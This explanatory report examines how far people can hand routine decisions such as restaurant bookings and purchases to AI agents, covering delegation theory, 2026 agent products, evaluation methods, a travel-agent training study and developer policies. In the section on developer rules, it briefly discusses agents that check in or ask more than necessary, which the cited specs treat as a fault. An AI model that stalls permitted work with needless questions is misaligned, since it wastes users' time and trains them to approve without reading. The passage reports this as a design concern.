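# Delegating routine decisions to AI agents: what it would require of agents and of the people who trust them

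## What it means to hand a routine decision to an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that uses a large language model to plan and take actions for a person, such as sending a message, booking a table or paying a bill. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta began offering such agents to individual customers for everyday errands. Many of these errands involve a routine decision, such as which groceries to order, which train to take or how to answer an invitation. A routine decision is a recurring, usually low-stakes choice that depends on personal preference. A person who hands over an errand must also decide who makes that choice.

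The request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" contains four tasks, and a person could delegate any of them separately. The first is finding the options, which means working out which restaurant "usual" refers to, checking which tables are free and looking for substitutes if there are none. The second is choosing between seven o'clock and half past eight or, if the restaurant is full, between another restaurant and another evening. The third is making a commitment, which may involve money, such as a deposit or a card number held against a no-show, or only a promise in the user's name that four people will turn up. The fourth is telling the user what happened, which may take no more than the word "done".

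Delegation begins when an agent acts on the options it has found and ranked, instead of only advising the user. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, makes the same distinction between assistive systems, which support a decision but leave the action under direct human control, and agentic systems, which act in the user's name. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email as an example. A chatbot helps draft a reply, whereas an agent can in theory receive the message, work out what the user might want to say and send the answer.

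Delegation comes in degrees. Under bounded delegation, the agent does much of the work within set limits, but the person still approves the decision or makes the final choice. Under full delegation, the agent makes the routine decision and carries it out, and the person gives approval only at the end, if at all. The seven-word restaurant request could describe either arrangement.

### How an agent carries out a request

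Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, instead of following a fixed script as older software did. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs the person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent handling an expense claim reads each receipt, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may notice that it doesn't know the cap and pause to ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

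Four components produce this behaviour. The model interprets and decides. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule against submitting anything without confirmation. Tools are the services the agent can operate, such as a calendar or a booking site. The environment determines which files, accounts and websites the agent can reach. The same model can therefore act for the user in one product and only give advice in another. Without access to a payment card, for example, it can recommend a restaurant that requires a deposit but cannot book it.

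To pick the right restaurant, the agent also needs some representation of the person. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in the notation of decision theory. An ordinary agent follows a policy π(*a* | *s*, *h*), which gives the probability of each action *a*. Here *s* is what the agent can observe outside itself, such as tomorrow's free tables, and *h* is what it has accumulated internally, such as its memory and the steps it has already taken. A personalised agent follows π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*), where *p* represents the user's preferences, so the same request can lead to different bookings for different people.

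The agent can only estimate the user's preferences. It does so from historical data, which exist before the task starts (such as a year of past bookings), and interaction data, which arise during the task (such as a correction or a slow reply). Some preferences are explicit, meaning the user has stated them, and the agent has to infer the others from behaviour. A hidden need is a preference or constraint that the user has not stated but that matters to the right choice. For example, tomorrow's guest may be unable to climb the stairs to the usual table, which the agent could not learn from last year's bookings.

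### The principal-agent problem

Economists studied delegation long before it involved software. They call the person who delegates the principal and the person who acts the agent, and they study what goes wrong when the two have different information or aims. Drawing on organisation theory, Mateescu explains that principals delegate because they lack the attention, expertise or information to manage everything themselves. When they delegate, they give up some direct control.

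One half of the problem is that the principal knows less than the agent about what the agent did. *Work Agents*, a survey of systems that carry out digital work, gives a way of seeing how much less. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, write the assessment of a delegated task as a function of five things:

*S* = *V*(*T*, *E*₀, *τ*, *E*, *O*)

Here *T* is the task with its constraints and permissions, *E*₀ is the state of the files and applications at the start, *τ* is the sequence of actions and responses, *E* is the state at the moment of checking, and *O* is the outcome. A diner who reads "booked, 7.30, table for four" has the outcome and remembers the request, but does not have *τ*. To find out whether the agent overlooked a free table at seven, the diner would have to go through its search, which could easily take longer than booking by hand. Full inspection reduces the time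 saved by delegating any task, but a small task saves so little time that almost any inspection uses it up.

Nobody can specify everything in advance, so an agent will always meet gaps in its instructions. Complete instructions for booking a restaurant would have to cover having no free tables, a changed menu, a deposit, a private party in the next room, and much else that the user would not think of until it came up. Anthropic divides these gaps into those the agent can close by looking something up and those that depend on preference or intent, which only the user can settle. It considers telling the two apart one of the harder unsolved problems in building agents.

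Between people, principals soften the problem by choosing agents with good reputations, paying them by results, checking some of their work and limiting what they may do. Payment by results has no direct counterpart here, since the software draws no wage and the commercial interests belong to the company that supplies it. Limits and checks carry over more easily. Mateescu proposes five conditions under which delegation to an AI agent is legitimate:

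- The user has actually authorised the activity and can withdraw the authority; accepting general terms of service does not count.
- The authority has a bounded scope, for example a spending limit or a list of matters that need fresh permission.
- The user can reconstruct what the agent did and under which instruction.
- The user can interrupt, revise or refuse.
- Repeated delegation does not wear away the user's own capacity to supervise and judge.

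These proposals are normative, and Mateescu does not test them on users. But they do show that delegation can go wrong even when an agent makes a booking without any technical error, if the user never meant to give it the power to make that booking.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

A principal who cannot inspect an agent's work has to decide how far to depend on the agent. Trust is the willingness to depend on it, and reliance is actually doing so. The two often differ. Someone in a hurry may rely on an agent's booking without much trusting it, while a careful person may trust an agent and still read through every order.

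*Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on people working with automated systems, gives the usual account of how trust should work. They treat trust as an attitude that matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, trust guides how much people rely on a system, but workload, time pressure and the effort of using the system also affect reliance. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads people to use automation where it fails, while distrust falls short of that capability and leads them to do without automation that would have helped.

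Lee and See add two finer measures of trust. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how far it attaches to a particular function or occasion rather than to the whole system. Both matter for an agent that does many kinds of errand. Suppose it books the usual restaurant correctly 19 times in 20 but chooses a suitable birthday present 12 times in 20. Calibrated trust would be high for restaurant bookings and low for presents. A user who trusts it equally with both, at a level that suits the average, will check restaurant bookings needlessly and accept too many bad presents. Accepting the agent's choice or report when it is wrong is over-reliance.

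Calibrating trust also requires feedback, which users get on some routine decisions but not others. If an agent makes a booking at the wrong branch, the user finds out on arrival. But the user may never find out that a fare cost twelve pounds more than necessary, and will then trust the agent more because of a decision it got wrong.

### Software agents before language models

In the early 1990s, researchers were building software to take over small personal choices. *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, described agents that handled email, scheduled meetings, filtered news and recommended entertainment. They started with little knowledge and learned by watching the user, taking corrections, training on examples and consulting other users' agents. When a new message arrived, the email agent found the most similar situations in its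 memory, predicted what the user would do and attached a confidence level to the prediction.

The user set two thresholds for the agent's confidence. The agent offered a suggestion and waited if its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence was also above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted and reported afterwards. The same agent could therefore advise on some matters and decide others. Maes expected the agent's gradual learning to help users trust it, because they would have time to form an idea of how it made decisions.

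Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland thought this was the wrong goal. He had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people act on visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He and Maes debated in public in 1997, and the magazine *interactions* published the exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman argued that people want predictable tools and want to feel that they did the job themselves, and that talk of intelligent agents obscures who is responsible when something goes wrong. Maes answered that computers now served untrained users, who faced more information and more tasks than anyone could manage by hand, so some of the work had to go on without their attention. She wanted to keep the direct interface, because users would need a good one to understand and control an agent.

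In the same year, Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis drew on management research about how people delegate to other people in *Delegating to Software Agents*. They concluded that delegating is itself work, since the delegator must explain the job, judge whether to trust whoever does it and keep some control over the result. People often decide that doing the job themselves is easier. Designers of agents would have to reduce that work before anyone delegated much.

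Language models have made it easier to explain a task to an agent. Maes's agents each worked in a narrow domain and needed examples before they could predict anything, while a current agent accepts a request in ordinary words and navigates a website on its own. Judging and controlling the agent have, if anything, become harder, because a user now has to assess one system's competence at dozens of different jobs.

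### Personal agents on offer in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, which its announcement, *Introducing dots*, describes as "always-on agents". According to the Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 applications and learns the user's preferences as they work together. Only Pro subscribers could use dots at first, but OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses, such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or watching several websites for apartments that fit a budget. In another example, the dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Plus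 subscribers in the United States can also complete purchases inside ChatGPT, again with their approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, is at an earlier stage. It opened on 21 October 2026 as a research preview with a waiting list for US subscribers to two paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the agent sends a short brief each morning on what matters across the user's connected applications, monitors those applications during the day and takes on tasks from scheduling meetings to building sales forecasts. The company intends it for professionals and small-business owners.

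Meta's Muse, which became available to adults in the United States on 8 September, is meant for household life as well as work. According to Meta, as Ortutay reports, it sends email, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates on the user's behalf. Meta's *Introducing Muse* adds that it learns from conversations with its user. Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which Mateescu uses as an example, comes closest to the request at the start of this section. Users can ask it to reserve a restaurant table, and it works while they do something else.

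Nearly all of this comes from the sellers, so it shows what the products are for but gives little evidence of how often they get things right. Even so, the descriptions agree on the person's role, and by default the products are for bounded delegation. The agent finds the options and makes many of the choices, and the person gives approval at the point of commitment. Duet, for instance, decides which messages need the user and which can wait, and Anthropic promises that it checks with the user before acting on the user's behalf. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) describes this more narrowly, as approval before certain actions. According to Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026), Muse makes a plan and proceeds once the user authorises it.

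Users can choose what an agent may do without approval, and some products already let them delegate a small decision entirely. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a feature called Custom Rules, which lets a dot's owner define what it may do on its own. Anthropic's permissions guide describes three settings for Claude's browser extension. In the manual setting, Claude asks for approval before it acts. In the automatic setting, it keeps working, blocks whatever it judges unsafe and asks when needed. In the third setting, it neither pauses nor automatically checks its actions, and Anthropic advises using it only with complete trust in everything the task involves. 9to5Google reports that Claude can also answer a Gmail message and send the reply without the user seeing it first, if the user has chosen not to require approval.

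These agents also differ from a one-off booking service in how long the job lasts. In their survey of work agents, Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends on delivery from responsibilities that stay open across later events. The restaurant request ends with a confirmed table, but watching for apartments has no set end, and a user who asked for it in October may want something different by December.

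### Simulated users and AI judges

To test whether an agent chooses well for a person, researchers need people with known preferences and a way to score the result. Trials with real users are slow and expensive, and no two conversations run the same way. Many experiments therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a fixed profile. For a restaurant booking, the experimenters might write that the person is vegetarian, dislikes eating after eight and will not pay a deposit, and instruct the model to mention these facts only if the agent asks. The agent under test sees the request but not the profile. The experimenters then compare the booking with the profile and count how many of the person's needs the agent discovered and met. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) uses a similar set-up, in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline and a program compares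 the company's final database with the state that correct handling would have left.

Testing an agent on simulated users gives every test a known right answer and lets researchers repeat it thousands of times. But a simulated user has only the needs that the experimenters wrote down, does not get bored with questions unless told to, and does not have to live with the agent's decision. Such tests are therefore good evidence of whether an agent can get information that someone is ready to give, but much weaker evidence of how real people react to being asked or whether they come to trust the agent.

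Programs, humans or other models can score an agent's work, as Xu and colleagues note in the same survey. Programs work where success leaves a definite trace. In AndroidWorld, a test of agents that operate phones, a messaging task counts as complete only when the intended message appears in the phone's database. A program can likewise confirm that a reservation exists, but it cannot easily tell whether the restaurant suited the occasion. For questions like that, researchers often use an AI judge, a language model that receives the task, a set of criteria and the agent's work, and returns a verdict. In PresentBench, a test of slide-making, a model judge checks the slides against a checklist written for each task.

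How much to trust such a judge depends on how often it agrees with people on the same material. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. It also found that model judges could favour longer answers and be swayed by the order in which the answers appeared. A judge that agrees with people about chatbot answers may not agree with a particular person about what suits them. If the profile leaves out the guest who cannot climb stairs, the simulated user will not complain about an upstairs table, and a judge working from the same profile will mark the booking as correct.

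## The case for full delegation

The simplest argument for handing over routine decisions is the time they take. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Americans spent an average of 0.69 hours a day buying goods and services in 2025, or about 250 hours a year. Phone calls, post and email took another 0.19 hours a day. An agent could not take over all of this, since people still need to try on shoes, for example, but it could do much of the comparing, ordering and rearranging.

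Coyle (2024), in *Why Digital Technologies Make Life More Complicated*, points out that digital self-service has moved work from paid staff to customers. Someone who files a tax return with software saves an accountant's fee but does the filing unpaid. An agent that did the filing would relieve the customer of that work.

In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority notes that households with little time or confidence struggle most to find good deals, switch providers, understand tariffs and manage subscriptions, and get worse results as a consequence. An agent could compare energy tariffs continuously, within limits set by the user, for someone who now does it once every few years. The regulator says this benefit depends on agents becoming reliable.

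The best evidence on time saved at home concerns chatbots, not agents. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. People who take up ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, or may start using it because something in their lives has changed. To address this, the study predicted adoption from each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that already spent much of their time on sites that do things a chatbot could do were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later.

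Adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing more than fourfold but did not change the time spent on productive tasks. Blank and colleagues combined this pattern with a model of how households divide their time and inferred that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 per cent more efficient. Stanford (2026) gives job hunting, travel planning and shopping as examples of these "digital chores".

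That figure depends heavily on the model. The researchers could see how long people spent on chores but not how much they got done, and the time spent did not fall. The records also leave out phones. Richer and younger households adopted ChatGPT faster, and the gap widened over the period, so the people the regulator hopes to help may be the last to benefit. More importantly for delegation, everyone in the study still made their own choices. If a chatbot that only advises can roughly double the efficiency of household tasks, full delegation can save only the time people still spend reading the advice, choosing and carrying out the choice.

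### Searching and bargaining

Economists add that an agent may make better and quicker decisions than a busy person. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from Ronald Coase's idea of transaction costs, the costs of using a market. These include learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. The cost is often human labour, and an agent could do the same work for little more than the price of the computing.

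A person looking for a flat inspects a handful and uses rules of thumb to dismiss the rest, while an agent can read every review, request many quotes at once and keep looking for weeks. Some errands, such as getting ten quotes to fix a sink, would become worth doing. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to help where firms profit from customers' mistakes. Many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they use their phone, and an agent that knew their usage could avoid the error.

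Shahidi and colleagues describe the demand for agents as derived demand, because people want the gas grill and get no satisfaction from watching an agent list gas grills. Someone who enjoys choosing a holiday, or who thinks that deciding has value in itself, will not accept this for every decision. But where people want only the result, an agent can be worth using even if it chooses less well than its user. Suppose it saves 40 minutes on a train booking but picks a fare that is £4 worse on average. Anyone who values their time at more than £6 an hour is better off.

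Agents could also have an advantage in bargaining. People settle partly because haggling takes time and attention. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start early and keep many negotiations going at once. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, connect this to older work on delegation, which found that a principal often does better with a negotiator who is less desperate to reach agreement. It is hard to hire a person with exactly the right amount of patience, but a user could in principle set an agent's patience in software. Hadfield and Koh warn that if everyone did so, a race to the bottom could destroy the gains from trading.

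Other gains may also shrink once everyone has an agent. Shahidi and colleagues point to job applications, where AI makes tailored letters so easy to write that employers can receive too many to pick out the right candidate. Sellers may respond to agents' better price comparisons by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) adds that easier search helps a person avoid a poor match but also affects what later customers can learn from earlier customers' feedback.

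Even a single agent poses a more basic difficulty, because it searches for what it believes the user wants. Hadfield and Koh call the gap between the user's preferences and the agent's choice a wedge, and compare its effect to that of a person making mistakes. They cite a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for matches for people they represent slightly inaccurately. When enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting two candidates than by sending a clone to search an infinite population. Liang's model is about matching people with one another, but the same reasoning applies to hotels, where comparing 10,000 of them helps little if the agent is wrong about what makes one good.

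Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect adoption to depend on how complicated the user's preferences are. An AI agent has far more to get wrong when buying a house than when selling one, because a seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbourhood and much else.

### The cost of asking

An agent could make fewer mistakes by checking every choice with the user, but confirming choices, like inspecting the agent's work, soon uses up the time the user saves by delegating a small errand. A diner who has to approve the restaurant, the time, the table and the deposit still makes four decisions.

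According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts require users of the company's coding agent to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and users approve 97 per cent of the prompts. In October the company announced that an automated check would replace this action-by-action approval by default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

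These figures come from a company with a product to promote, and they concern coding commands, which differ from everyday decisions such as booking a dinner reservation. The same users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them, so they did exercise control when asked about the whole approach. The evidence therefore better supports asking people fewer, larger questions than asking them none.

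### Full delegation as a design goal

An agent that asks few questions must therefore ask good ones, and in November 2024 researchers at Meta tried to build such an agent. *Towards Full Delegation* (Jiang, Ju et al., 2024) begins with repetitive or tedious jobs such as ordering groceries, dealing with customer service and planning holidays. It defines full delegation as handing such decisions to an agent that fits them to the person's needs and that the person trusts to do so. The researchers presented the work at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

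They propose four criteria for such an agent, under the name "APEC Agent Constitution":

- **Accuracy** is the quality of the final solution.
- **Proactivity** is whether the agent seeks out information that would help, including information the user has only implied.
- **Efficiency** is whether it reaches the goal with few interactions, such as questions to the user or calls to other software.
- **Credibility** is how reliably it achieves good outcomes, without inventing facts or contradicting itself.

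Most tests of agents at the time measured only the outcome, usually as a success rate, but Jiang and colleagues wanted to score the procedure too. An agent that asks fifty questions saves its user much less work than one that arrives at the same itinerary after eight. Users can also judge the procedure when the outcome is hard to check. A traveller who uses a wheelchair can tell whether the agent asked about it, even if they can't easily tell whether the hotel was the best one available.

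### Training the travel agent

Jiang and colleagues applied their criteria to the first stage of travel planning, finding out what the traveller wants. They first invented travellers, giving each a profile of 54 entries with random values. Eleven entries described the person (such as age, job, budget and disability), and the rest covered flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, down to preferred bathroom features.

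Different entries matter to different travellers, so the researchers had a language model rank the entries by importance for each traveller. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It received a few facts about the traveller and a main concern, such as total price or level of service, taken from a survey of 1,385 people who travel at least four times a year. The researchers counted the top 20 per cent of entries, about 11, as critical.

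A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, then wrote practice conversations between a travel agent and 10,000 of these travellers. The agent asked about one entry at a time, reasoning silently before each question, and the traveller volunteered nothing beyond the answer. The 405B model had the list of critical entries and was instructed to have the agent ask about them in order.

The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples. The researchers used the practice conversations to train three copies of the 8B model. One played the agent, another played the traveller, and the third, the "stenographer", filled in a 54-entry form from each finished conversation.

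Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate conversations, but not to tell a better one from a worse one. For that the researchers used direct preference optimisation. The agent held two conversations with the same simulated traveller, and a formula scored both. Training then made the agent more likely to produce the higher-scoring conversation and less likely to produce the other, relative to a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The researchers repeated the process with fresh conversations from the improved agent. The formula was:

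R = αRc + (1 − α)Ra

R is the reward for one conversation. Rc measures how accurately the stenographer's form matches the traveller's actual profile. Ra is the sum of three scores from an AI judge, again Llama 3.1 405B, which rated the agent from 1 to 5 on planning and prioritising its questions, asking proactively, and clarifying vague answers. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between Rc and Ra, and was 0.1 in the main experiment.

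That setting gives the judge a great deal of influence. Suppose one conversation has an accuracy of 0.45 and earns 12 marks out of 15, while another has 0.35 and earns 13. Under the published formula, the first scores 0.045 + 10.8 = 10.845 and the second 0.035 + 11.7 = 11.735. Training would favour the second, although it revealed less about the traveller. The paper mentions no rescaling that would change this. As Jiang and colleagues raised α to as high as 0.3, accuracy generally rose and the judge's marks gradually fell.

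### What the scores measured

The researchers tested the agent on 1,000 new simulated travellers and compared it with Llama models that were given instructions for the task but not trained on it.

| Model | Average rounds | Accuracy, all entries | Accuracy, critical entries | Clarification mark (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B | 15.49 | 0.231 | 0.301 | 3.90 |
| Untrained 70B | 15.49 | 0.243 | 0.308 | 3.84 |
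| 8B after fine-tuning | 9.39 | 0.261 | 0.417 | 3.68 |
| 8B after preference optimisation, second iteration | 9.77 | 0.279 | 0.425 | 4.13 |
| 8B after preference optimisation, second and third iterations combined | 11.36 | 0.296 | 0.448 | 3.79 |

The accuracy scores measure how closely the stenographer's form matches the traveller's profile at the end of the conversation. A score of 0.448 on critical entries means that about 45 per cent of them were correct, or roughly five out of 11. Efficiency is the accuracy gained per round of conversation.

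For 2024 this was a good result. The trained 8B model learned more of the critical entries than an untrained model almost nine times its size, and took about 11 rounds instead of 15.5. Agents could ask one question per round and there were 54 entries, so no agent in the test could ask about everything, and most of the skill lay in knowing what to ask first. Imitation accounted for nearly four fifths of the improvement over the untrained 8B model, and preference optimisation accounted for the rest. A variant that updated the reference model at each iteration reached a score of 0.458 on critical entries, but its conversations grew to 15.44 rounds, about as long as those of the untrained models.

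The comparison favors the trained agent in two ways. First, its practice conversations followed an importance ranking from Llama 3.1 8B, and the same model's rankings determined which entries were critical in the test. The untrained models had a list of possible questions but no guide to that ranking. Second, the untrained models were told that more than ten rounds would be great, which probably lengthened their conversations.

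Other flaws may instead have given the agent a lower score than its questions deserved. Jiang and colleagues examined 20 conversations with very low scores and traced 13 of the failures to the simulated traveller or the stenographer, which had invented answers, answered the wrong question or produced an unreadable form. The agent caused only four, and poor profiles caused the other three.

One of the sample conversations shows a different limitation. A traveller says early on that they need disability access. The agent then asks separately whether they need it in the hotel, in restaurants and at attractions, so four of its eight questions concern the same need. A human travel agent would have inferred the last three answers. But the agent had reason to ask, because the researchers had filled in the profiles at random, and a simulated traveller who needs an accessible hotel might well not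 need an accessible restaurant. Real preferences are much more closely related, and an agent trained on random ones has little chance to learn how.

### From simulated travellers to real ones

No real person delegated a trip to this agent. People took part only in the preparations, where some answered the travel survey and 58 Americans rated 200 of the practice conversations. The researchers used the ratings to choose their measures. They merged planning with prioritising because the two ratings were correlated, and dropped "helpfulness" because it overlapped with all the others.

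The agent also stopped once it had collected the preferences, and Jiang and colleagues left planning the itinerary to future work. In the restaurant example, a similar agent would learn what "usual" means but would not choose or book a table.

The same model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the practice conversations, supplied most of the reward during training and gave the final marks for behaviour. High marks therefore mainly show that the agent learned what that model rates highly.

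The gap between definition and measurement is widest for credibility. Jiang and colleagues define it as reliability but measure it by the clarification mark, which records whether the agent follows up when an answer is vague. Following up is useful, but an agent that does it can still recommend a hotel that doesn't exist. Even on this measure, the version with the highest accuracy in the main results scored 3.79, slightly below the untrained 70B model. Trust is also part of their definition of full delegation, but it played no role in the experiment.

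A year later, some real people delegated in full. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking them for approval. In the market whose deals were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. On average they rated the deals as fair, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

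The trial suggests that some people will happily give up the final say when a mistake costs little. One employee found, when he collected his purchases, that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. But the employees were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agent, and they were spending the company's money, mostly on inexpensive things. Anthropic also says it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

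## The case for keeping the final say

Supporters of bounded delegation want agents to stop for approval where a choice is costly, irreversible or personal, because mistakes in those choices are harder to fix. An employee whose agent buys a second snowboard can sell one of them. It is harder to recover from a non-refundable flight booked for the wrong weekend, or from accepting an invitation from a relative one would rather avoid.

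In the restaurant example, the agent would reserve a table at the usual place without asking, as long as the user could cancel free of charge. It would check with the user first if the restaurant required a £60 deposit, or if the only available tables were somewhere the user had never eaten.

A short calculation shows why these features matter. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has chosen wrongly, *q* the chance that the user notices the mistake when the agent asks, *L* the loss if the mistake goes through, and *c* the cost of the user's attention. Asking is worthwhile when

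*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent chooses wrongly one time in 20 and the user catches half of its mistakes. If a mistake costs £60, asking is worth £1.50 on average, which justifies seven and a half minutes of checking for someone who values their time at £12 an hour. If a mistake costs £4, asking is worth 10p, or 30 seconds. The cost of a mistake, *L*, is higher when the choice is expensive or can't be undone. The chance of a mistake, *p*, is higher when the choice is personal, because the agent is more likely to lack a fact that matters. A user who approves without reading catches no mistakes, so *q* is zero and asking achieves nothing.

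### How developers write the rule down

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and each trains its models to follow it. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions to handle situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants. One of the five values is human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

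An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated October 2025, set out detailed rules for delegated tasks (OpenAI, 2025). The wording may have changed since, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with its predecessor and finds the two similar in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to the company's approach.

Under those rules, an agent works within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand. The scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause. The scope also expires at a set time. The agent has to ask before going outside it, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

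In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved account, including a hotel near Canary Wharf. The agent replies with a single summary of the dates, three hotel nights, transfers, $4,000 budget and 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections before it books anything. The user approves these limits once rather than having to approve each booking.

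Users cannot switch this rule off, but they can agree to a wide scope. In another of the company's examples, a programmer has turned on a setting that applies code changes automatically, and the model edits the code without asking. Users can therefore fully delegate one kind of task.

Under the 2025 rules, agents should also prefer actions that are easy to undo. When asked to delete six months of promotional email, the agent offers to archive it instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them. Archiving reduces the loss from a mistake, so the agent has less need to ask about each message.

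Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, rely more on the model's judgement and reserve strict rules mainly for cases where errors would be severe or judgement may not be robust enough. They want Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, to respect the user's right to decide matters within their own life, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. They list checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a fault of an over-cautious model. They also don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks.

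Both companies therefore worry about agents that ask too many questions. Askell and Carlsmith say that needless questions make Claude more annoying and less useful. OpenAI warned in 2025 that confirming trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. That habit is the more serious problem for bounded delegation, because it would make users' approval worthless when it matters.

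Askell and Carlsmith accept any reliance on AI that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. By this test, most people could permanently delegate comparing energy tariffs. OpenAI's value of human agency is harder to apply to an agent that chooses for people. It fits best if deciding what to delegate counts as a person's own choice.

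These documents describe what the companies intend. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave accordingly.

### Four factors in the decision to delegate

Developers can write such rules without knowing whether people want them. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that four factors shape a person's willingness to delegate a task to AI. Motivation covers whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or considers it valuable. Difficulty covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it requires, along with confidence that a person can do it. Risk covers how likely failure is, how much harm it would do and whether someone must answer for it. Trust depends on whether the person thinks the AI can do the task, can explain itself and will protect their interests.

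Lubars and Tan expected people to delegate tasks they found difficult and keep tasks they cared about. They also expected trust to matter more when the risk was greater. To test this, they collected 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house, and recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant rated one task on all these factors and chose one of four arrangements: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI helps, the AI leads and the person helps, or the AI works alone. About half of the 992 usable answers were about doing the task oneself, and the rest were about asking someone else to do it.

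Most people wanted to lead, with the AI helping. Lubars and Tan averaged the answers for each of 100 tasks, and no average favoured full automation. The typical answer was more cautious than the bounded delegation that companies now sell, in which the agent leads and the person confirms.

Willingness to delegate was most closely related to trust. Among people who imagined doing the task themselves, belief in the machine's ability had a correlation of 0.52 with how much they chose to delegate (where 1 would be a perfect match), and belief that it would protect their interests had a correlation of 0.48. People delegated less when a task required social skill (−0.30) or creativity (−0.22). After correction for the number of tests, neither risk nor motivation was significantly related to delegation.

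The finding on risk casts doubt on the idea that people naturally keep control where the stakes are high. Participants thought it riskier to schedule an important business meeting than to read a bedtime story to their child, yet they would let the AI lead on the scheduling and wanted to do most of the reading themselves. Lubars and Tan attribute this to motivation. But only about five people rated each task, so such comparisons are suggestive at best, and the survey could easily have missed a weak effect of risk.

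### What people want from agents in 2026

The participants in 2019 had to imagine an AI that could do these things. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, put similar questions to 289 US adults who had all used AI. The survey had 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, ranging from recipe searches to support in emotional distress. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, supposing it could do all of it.

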